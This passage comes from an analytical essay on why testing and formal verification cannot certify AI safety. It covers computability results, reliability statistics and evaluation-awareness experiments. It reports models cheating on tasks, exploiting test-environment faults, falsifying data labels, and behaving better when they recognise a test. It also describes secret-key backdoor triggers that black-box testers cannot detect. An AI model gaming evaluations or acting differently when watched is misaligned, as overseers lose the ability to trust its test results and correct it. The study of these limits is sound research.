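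The theorem does not apply to a single finite machine, which exhaustive search can check in principle, or to all structures up to a stated size, even a billion gigabytes. It depends on certificates that cover structures of unlimited size. Gumbau Mezquita requires this coverage because a system that rewrites itself might become any of these structures.

He treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Suppose the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and does not change whether at least one other program is safe. Whether a program keeps its safe or unsafe status at the next step is then a non-trivial property of its behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine it for every program.

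This step assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on what the current program does, not on how its code does it. Retraining a neural network violates this assumption, because two networks with identical outputs but different weights can behave differently after the same update. The proof therefore does not cover retraining, although predicting the result may be just as hard.

A program that rewrites only its greeting, choosing from a list of harmless ones, keeps changing its behaviour and stays safe. Gumbau Mezquita is therefore wrong to conclude that only narrow AI, which has stopped changing its behaviour, can have a lasting certificate of safety. Like Rice's theorem, his theorem does not rule out a safety proof for the particular system that a designer builds. He notes that the theorem may no longer apply if designers allow a system only a small, fixed set of changes, though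 this would somewhat limit the system's ability to improve.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having a second AI supervise the first cannot solve the problem, because the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The proof assumes that each supervisor also rewrites itself, which a developer can prevent by freezing it. Freezing a supervisor does not show that it is reliable, but its reliability is then a question about one fixed system. He accepts that whether a particular AI ever goes wrong in the way he describes is an empirical matter.

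### Rulebooks for programs that an agent writes

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that decides whether each program written by an AI agent may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, and every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. If programs must never perform a certain operation, a rulebook can cover every violation, because the evidence is the step at which the operation occurs. But no rulebook can cover every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

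One of his examples is a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but to certify it, someone would have to prove the conjecture.

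Other rules are harder still, such as a rule that a program must publish the same output whichever of two secret values it receives, or that it must eventually answer every request. Neither rulebook can be complete for these rules. A program that has answered every request so far may ignore the next one, and a program that has left a request waiting for a year may still answer it.

Every sound rulebook leaves out infinitely many safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot contain such a certificate, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation.

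Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a related program to argue that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. In their definitions, a safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume is safe, and an AGI can solve every problem for which a human has a proof. People who trust the system can prove that the program always halts, but the system itself cannot give that answer. This result adds a limit on what a trusted verifier can answer, but it is not about harm. They say that more practical definitions of safety and trust may avoid the conflict.

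Pérez-Acle's main theorems assume programs with no limit on time or memory. If programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can settle every case by running the program until the limit. It cannot always be right and always be much faster than that, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Some real gatekeepers work within this constraint by rejecting some safe programs. For example, the eBPF verifier screens small extensions to an operating system and admits only those it can prove safe.

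To see how often the difficulty arises, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. For the longest programs, an 8-step test wrongly approved 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test wrongly approved 0.2 per cent, and tests of 128 steps or more wrongly approved none. He describes the difficulty as "adversarial rather than typical". He does not offer the figures as an estimate for real agents, and random programs are a poor guide to what a capable model would write, especially one trying to get past the safety checker.

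He advises people who write rules to define compliance by something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This follows from his theorem if the aim is evidence that a machine can check. But such a rule may not prevent harm, since a program can publish the statement and then steal the data. Compliance with disclosure laws for frontier models can likewise be checked, but it does not rule out harm.

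### Complexity and compliance

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that verification must fail once a case contains enough information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. In Hasan's set-up, x describes one interaction: the input, the system's output and the policy that the output must satisfy. The theorem states that, for any sound formal system and any large enough n, there is no x for which the system can prove

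x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n.

Suppose the system could prove that some string x has no description shorter than n bits. A short program could then search through all the system's proofs until it found one of such a statement for n, and print the x it refers to. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, the program would itself be a description of x shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement the system proved.

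Hasan infers that no formal verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This doesn't follow, because a formal system that cannot prove a case is highly complex may still be able to prove that it is compliant. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a sound formal system cannot prove K(x) > n for any x once n is large enough, a result that does not involve AI or policies. For example, a policy might require a car to stay below 30 kilometres an hour, and x might include an hour of noisy camera footage. Nobody could prove how complex the footage is, but a checker can certify every compliant case by comparing the recorded speed with 30.

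Hasan recommends that an AI system attach a proof of compliance to each output. This can be a sensible design because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. But it would still be subject to the limit Hasan claims, since if the formal system cannot certify a case, it contains no proof to attach.

### Two models that pass the same tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) directly addresses behavioural testing. It assumes that the tester sees a finite set of interactions and that models may respond to signs that they are being tested. It also assumes that two models exist that behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Those tests therefore cannot distinguish the two models. The proof is short because assuming that such a pair exists already assumes most of the conclusion.

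In his illustration, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use do. Two agents pass every test. One always avoids the lava, while the other takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not.

The same reasoning applies to a lift that passes every inspection and later fails. Lift inspections are still informative, because a lift works no better when an inspector is present. An AI model might behave better when it is being tested, and only experiments can show whether real models do.

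Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that is more useful for designing tests. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test or in real use. I is zero if the observations reveal nothing about this. If tests and real use are equally likely and the observations always give the answer away, I is about 0.69. The probability of any given kind of action can differ between tests and real use by at most

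√(2I).

If I is 0.005, the rate of harmful actions in real use can be at most 10 percentage points higher than in the tests. To lower that limit to one in a million, I would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³. The bound gives testers a reason to make tests resemble real use, but for rare catastrophes the resemblance would have to be almost perfect. Any systematic difference in the inputs counts towards I, even if the model does not detect that it is being tested.

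Santos-Grueiro says that behavioural tests are still informative despite his theorem. He recommends reading a pass as evidence about the conditions tested, which follows from the theorem. He also argues that verifying alignment would require information from inside the model. The theorem shows that behaviour alone is not enough to verify alignment. It does not show that internal evidence would be enough, and he describes the link between internal features and reliable alignment as an open problem.

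*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a more optimistic result about evidence from inside the model. It derives minimum error rates for testers who see only inputs and outputs, when their tests rarely reach the conditions that trigger bad behaviour. It also describes models whose trigger depends on a secret key, so that such testers cannot tell them from safe models with any realistic amount of computing power. According to the paper, probing the model's internals overcomes both obstacles. This works on a real model only if the dangerous behaviour leaves a trace that the probe can detect.

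## How much safety a finite number of tests can support

The best-known statement of the limits of testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in a lecture titled *On the reliability of programs* that programmers can use tests very effectively "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". His example was a university computer that multiplied 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at 2¹⁴ a second the machine would need about 30,000 years to do them all.

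In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (July 1970), Dijkstra also called random sampling "hopelessly inadequate", because a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra's remark, quoted in its title, is not literally true of a function with few enough inputs to test them all.

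Dijkstra wanted programs to be flawless, and he compared a program that fails once to a mathematical conjecture with one counterexample. He proposed writing each program with a proof in mind, as seL4's developers later did, but nobody knows how to do that for a frontier model. Every frontier model has flaws, so a regulator would want to know how often it fails, and a random sample of tests can put an upper limit on that rate.

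### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a tester tries it on n independently chosen inputs. The chance that every test passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the tester can look for the rate at which its chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n clean tests, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such series in 20 would come out clean.

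Doctors use this rule for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations cannot rule out a death rate of 3 per cent. Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that no one in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If the model in the break-in test had failed to fetch the file in all 100 runs, its true success rate could still have been as high as 3 per cent. A single success would have raised that upper limit to about 4.7 per cent.

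Even a low limit on the failure rate allows many failures when a product is widely used. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. The table assumes one billion queries a day.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still open at 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
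| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the real number of failures may be zero. The limits also depend on what counts as a use. Suppose all 10,000 tests were requests for help with a weapon, and one real use in a million is such a request. A billion uses a day would then include 1,000 of these requests, and the limit would be 0.3 harmful answers a day instead of 300,000. Testers who concentrate on dangerous requests learn much more from the same number of tests, provided they know which ones are dangerous.

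### Why aircraft engineers could not test their way to certainty

Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago. The requirement most often quoted for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this amounts to about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement is so strict because the aircraft are used so much, and the same reasoning applies to a popular AI model.

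That year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Running one copy until it failed would take an average of 1,141,550 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure is too little data for a reliable estimate.

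Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the required testing enough to make it practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs take longer and achieve less. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show that it did not. The same problem arises when a developer retrains a model after a failed test, because the old version's passing results apply to the new one only if the retraining did no damage elsewhere.

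Another hope was to combine several imperfect programs. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are hard for every version.

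AI developers often stack safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a filter that screens its answers. Suppose each safeguard misses one attack in 1,000. Together they miss one in a million if their mistakes are independent, but one in 1,000 if the same attacks get past both. Testing each safeguard separately cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

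The waiting times for aircraft apply when a test takes about as long as real use. Butler and Finelli mention an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. A language model that answers short questions shares some of this advantage, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for users. If each test cost one cent, 3 billion tests would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford.

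Someone must also judge every answer, and Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, people would have to review 300,000 false alarms. Tests in which a model works as an agent for hours are much slower, so the comparison with aircraft fits them better.

Butler and Finelli call the engineers' position a "terrible bind". The engineers could either accept a reliability requirement low enough to test or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they liked neither option.

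### What the tester believed beforehand

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate, but it does not give the probability that the next million uses will go well. To calculate that, one needs a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini start with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates alike and is meant to represent ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of going a further t hours without one is then

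t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, there is an even chance that the next thousand will also be clean. An even chance of a billion more clean hours requires observing a billion clean hours first.

The result is almost the same for separate tests. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the chance of n clean tests is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of 2n is 1/(2n + 1). The chance of n more passes after the first n is the second divided by the first:

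(n + 1) / (2n + 1).

For large n, this probability is just over one half. After 10,000 clean tests, the odds that the next one will pass are about 10,000 to one, but the odds that the next 10,000 will all pass are only about even.

A uniform prior is only one way to represent ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting results when no failure has occurred. Another common prior, which gives more weight to low failure rates, raises the result of Littlewood and Strigini's formula from 50 per cent to 71. They accept that people can quibble about the prior, but point out that changing it cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

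Someone with good reason to expect a reliable system can start from a more favourable prior, but most of their confidence then comes from that prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To conclude this, she must have put the chance at about 46 per cent before the test began.

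The maker's record is one possible source of such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Developers build new frontier models to do things earlier ones could not, so ten releases without a disaster would be weak grounds for claiming the same 92 per cent for the next model.

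Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants relied on separate backup systems for any further reliability they needed. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests without a failure support a claim of one in 10,000. Aviation authorities certified software on other grounds, such as good engineering practice. Restricting an AI agent's permissions, as in the customer database example, is the equivalent of the nuclear approach.

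### When real use differs from the tests

All these figures assume that test inputs come from the same population as the inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini write that a product's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no method for converting results from one environment to another. Developers of frontier models have a related difficulty before release, because nobody has yet put the new model to real use.

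Attackers break the assumption because they look for the inputs that fail. Suppose a model never gives ordinary users a harmful answer but gives one to attackers once in 100 attempts. A tester who draws 10,000 inputs from ordinary use will see no failures and conclude that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. If attackers later make up 5 per cent of all use, the true rate will be 5 in 10,000. A determined attacker can do more damage than this calculation implies, because an attacker who finds a wording that works every time can reuse and publish it. The average failure rate among past users puts no limit on how often that wording will appear.

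New uses cause the same problem even when nobody intends harm. After release, companies connect a model to their databases, translate its instructions into other languages or give it jobs the testers never thought of. Jones and colleagues observe that data from a trial with early users can partly correct for the difference between testing and actual use, but cannot account for changes over time.

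The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. If testers use only skilled attacks, they will probably overstate how often ordinary users get harmful answers. Such results are still useful if the tester reports them as a failure rate under those attacks, but misleading if someone treats them as a rate for all use. It is also misleading to treat a clean result on past attacks as an upper limit on the failure rate under future ones.

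### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. Since a model's choice of words is partly random, it might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate this by repeating the request many times. For one specific answer, she can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to successive words.

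The worst request in a larger set is likely to be worse, and Jones and colleagues found a pattern in how much worse it gets. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by roughly the same factor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when requests are ten times rarer. If this trend continues, the exponent will be 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, although the tester may have seen only refusals. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set.

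The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which is quick to calculate but only a proxy for useful help.

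These forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores. In a separate comparison that used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten.

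A billion uses a day is more than 10,000 times the largest number in these experiments, and the trend may not hold that far. The forecasts also assume that test and real requests come from the same population, and that attackers do not learn from refusals. The method therefore reduces the number of tests needed, but those tests must still be representative of real use.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how much testers miss when they record one answer per question. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without any of the tricks attackers use to get around refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74.0 per cent of them. The share rose from 1.6 to 63.9 per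 cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B.

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could greatly affect the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of the questions would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was much lower with the same judge, which suggests that false alarms are not the main explanation.

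Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, collect harmful answers from it, and correct for how much more likely it is than the original to give them. The unsafe version might give a certain harmful answer half the time, while the original gives it once in 20,000 attempts. The tester then counts each appearance of the answer as 1/10,000 of a failure, and the average comes out at the correct 1 in 20,000. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

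Rewording a question, even with no intent to trick the model, could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what users will encounter. Angell and colleagues report that estimates for a set of questions can predict the average and highest risk on new questions. Their method requires access to the model's internals, and the quick version of Jones and colleagues' method requires the model's word probabilities. An outside evaluator who can only type questions and read answers cannot use either, so the value of a testing mandate depends partly on the access it gives evaluators.

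### What a pass is worth

A release decision usually concerns a whole model, and arithmetic shows how much passing a test should lower the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous in some agreed sense, and that a test flags 60 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 40 | 100 |
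| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, or about 4.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before the test. A pass therefore cuts the probability of danger by more than half, even though the test misses two in five dangerous models. Of the 105 flagged models, 60 are dangerous, so a flag raises the probability from 10 to 57 per cent. A flag is a strong reason to look more closely before release, though neither result is proof.

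After a model passes, the odds that it is dangerous equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability that a dangerous model passes, divided by the probability that a safe one does. Here that ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Someone who thought beforehand that 50 per cent of such models were dangerous should lower the figure to about 30 per cent after a pass, while someone who started at 1 per cent should end at about 0.4 per cent. Their estimates remain far apart, so two people can accept a test as evidence and still disagree about whether to release the model.

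A second test with the same error rates would lower the share of passing models that are dangerous from 4.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent if the two tests made their mistakes independently. If both tests missed the same 40 dangerous models, the regulator would learn almost nothing new about the danger from a second pass. As with the separately written aircraft programs, a different kind of test is likely to add more information than a repeat of the first.

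The catch rate largely determines how much a pass is worth. With 10 per cent of models dangerous and 5 per cent of safe ones flagged, the results are:

| Dangerous models caught | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows the catch rate of real tests of frontier models with any precision. To measure it, evaluators would need many models already known to be dangerous. They could make some on purpose and see how many the test caught, but planted dangers may be easier or harder to catch than those that arise by accident. The 10 per cent starting figure is also a judgement, since frontier models are few and each differs from the last.

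Whether 4.5 per cent is low enough depends on the harm. A company might accept that chance of a flaw it could repair the next day, but a government should not accept that chance of a catastrophe. In the example, the test would stop 60 dangerous models that would otherwise reach users, but it would also delay 45 safe ones. These benefits depend on dangerous models failing more often than safe ones. If dangerous models could recognise the test and behave well during it, the catch rate might fall to 5 per cent, and a model that passed would still have a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous.

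## Experiments on models that behave differently when tested

The calculations about samples and failure rates assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. That assumption is safe for lifts and most other products, but a model that recognises a test can break it, and running more tests of the same kind does not help. If a model gave harmful answers only when it saw no sign of a test, 3 billion tests without a harmful answer would put no upper bound on how often it gave them to users. Evaluation awareness would limit what tests can prove even if Rice's theorem were false and the number of possible inputs were small.

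To behave differently when tested, a model must be able to recognise a test and change its behaviour in response. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can now do both, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A model might behave well because it detects that it is being evaluated, or badly because it treats the test as a simulation without consequences.

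### How well models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognize tests by asking them directly. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to a test. The researchers calculated how likely a random test transcript was to score higher than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

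Some of this may have little to do with recognising tests. When six models judged one another's transcripts of real use, all of them rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues offer a correction for this, but the range above does not include it. They treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. This holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

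A model can also detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models, whose weights anyone can download. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the difference as a simple measure of how test-like an input appears inside the model. At each model's best layer, this measure distinguished honesty-test questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the internal measure barely predicted which ones did. Honesty tests differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, which may account for part of the separation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, reports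 that such internal signals persist when researchers rewrite the prompts as a control.

The easiest sign to count is a remark in a model's written reasoning that it may be in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. The higher figure is not a rate for any released model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) later examined a broader category, reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. This reasoning increased during a part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model that came before any safety training, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. Developers can therefore produce it while training a model only to solve problems.

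Rates for the newest models are higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found remarks about being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent.

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Statistically, 10,000 runs are enough to say with confidence that Astra's true rate in that task is below 0.3 per cent. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had little time for testing.

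### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, researchers have to vary that knowledge and keep the task the same. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task on which they could cheat, and in some runs added a sentence identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the sentence because it had been the most revealing change in an earlier experiment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed public benchmark task that contained no deliberate bait, so its low cheating rates on baited tasks may overstate its honesty.

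Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that researchers in India ran a similar experiment on ten less advanced models. They gave each model everyday dilemmas with a rule that required it to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. Averaged over 32 values, the increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. The rules were worded differently for each value, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording. In both experiments, the researchers told the model that it was being tested or watched, whereas in an ordinary test the model has to infer this.

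Other researchers have intervened in the model's reasoning or internal activity, with mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that Apollo and OpenAI changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing remarks about being tested. A similar 2026 experiment on open reasoning models found small effects at most. When researchers altered models' internal sense of being tested, the size and direction of the change in safety-relevant behaviour varied between models.

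Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar cases from anonymised records of real coding work. The difference ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Evaluators usually fear the opposite, that models will behave better when tested. The models remarked that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs.

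A model's interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it detected a test. A model respected warnings 61.3 per cent of the time when it correctly identified them as the subject of the test, but 22.8 per cent of the time when it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions. This is a correlation, and a model that misreads a situation may fail for other reasons too. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test and real cases only roughly.

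An evaluator therefore cannot work out from an overall rate of awareness how far, or in which direction, to correct a test result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous.

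### Laboratory rates and deployed systems

These percentages don't measure how often released models misbehave. Apollo's figures come from scenarios designed to provoke deception. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, the model showed awareness in 9.6 per cent of them. The rate in the original records was 0.76 per cent, though those came from a mixture of other models.

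Released models also work under conditions that many tests leave out. OpenAI ran several of its tests without the product's filters and monitoring, so a model that fails one of these tests will not necessarily cause harm in use. But customers' tasks, tools and data differ from those of OpenAI's employees.

Models can also mistake real work for a test. In Hsu and Arnesen's records of real use, between 4.6 and 23.5 per cent of cases contained a remark about being tested. If a model behaves worse when it suspects a test, these mistakes could cause real harm. A laboratory comparison of "test" with "real use" would not show how often they occur.

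### How awareness changes the value of a pass

Suppose that most of the 100 dangerous models in the earlier example of 1,000 recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 10 per cent of them instead of 60. Ninety dangerous models then pass along with the same 855 safe ones, and the probability that a passing model is dangerous is

90 / (90 + 855) ≈ 9.5%.

Passing the test now lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent. The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, in which safe models behave worse in the test than in use.

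| Invented case | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Danger after a pass | Danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of awareness | 60% | 5% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Dangerous models behave better in tests | 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Safe models behave worse in tests | 60% | 30% | 6.0% | 18% |

In the second case, a pass gives almost no reassurance, but a flag still almost doubles the probability that a model is dangerous. In the third, a pass is still informative, but the regulator would hold up 270 safe models to catch 60 dangerous ones. No published experiment shows which case is closest to the truth for a frontier model.

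### When a test yields no usable number

A test can also fail to produce a result. In June 2026, METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

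| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a law had delayed the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under the first method and failed under the other two. More runs would narrow the intervals, but evaluators would still have to choose how to count the cheating.

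METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also found the open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle that question.

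Apollo faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Heidari and colleagues explain that Apollo considered its tests unreliable because the model remarked so often on being tested.

### Arvan's argument and the replies

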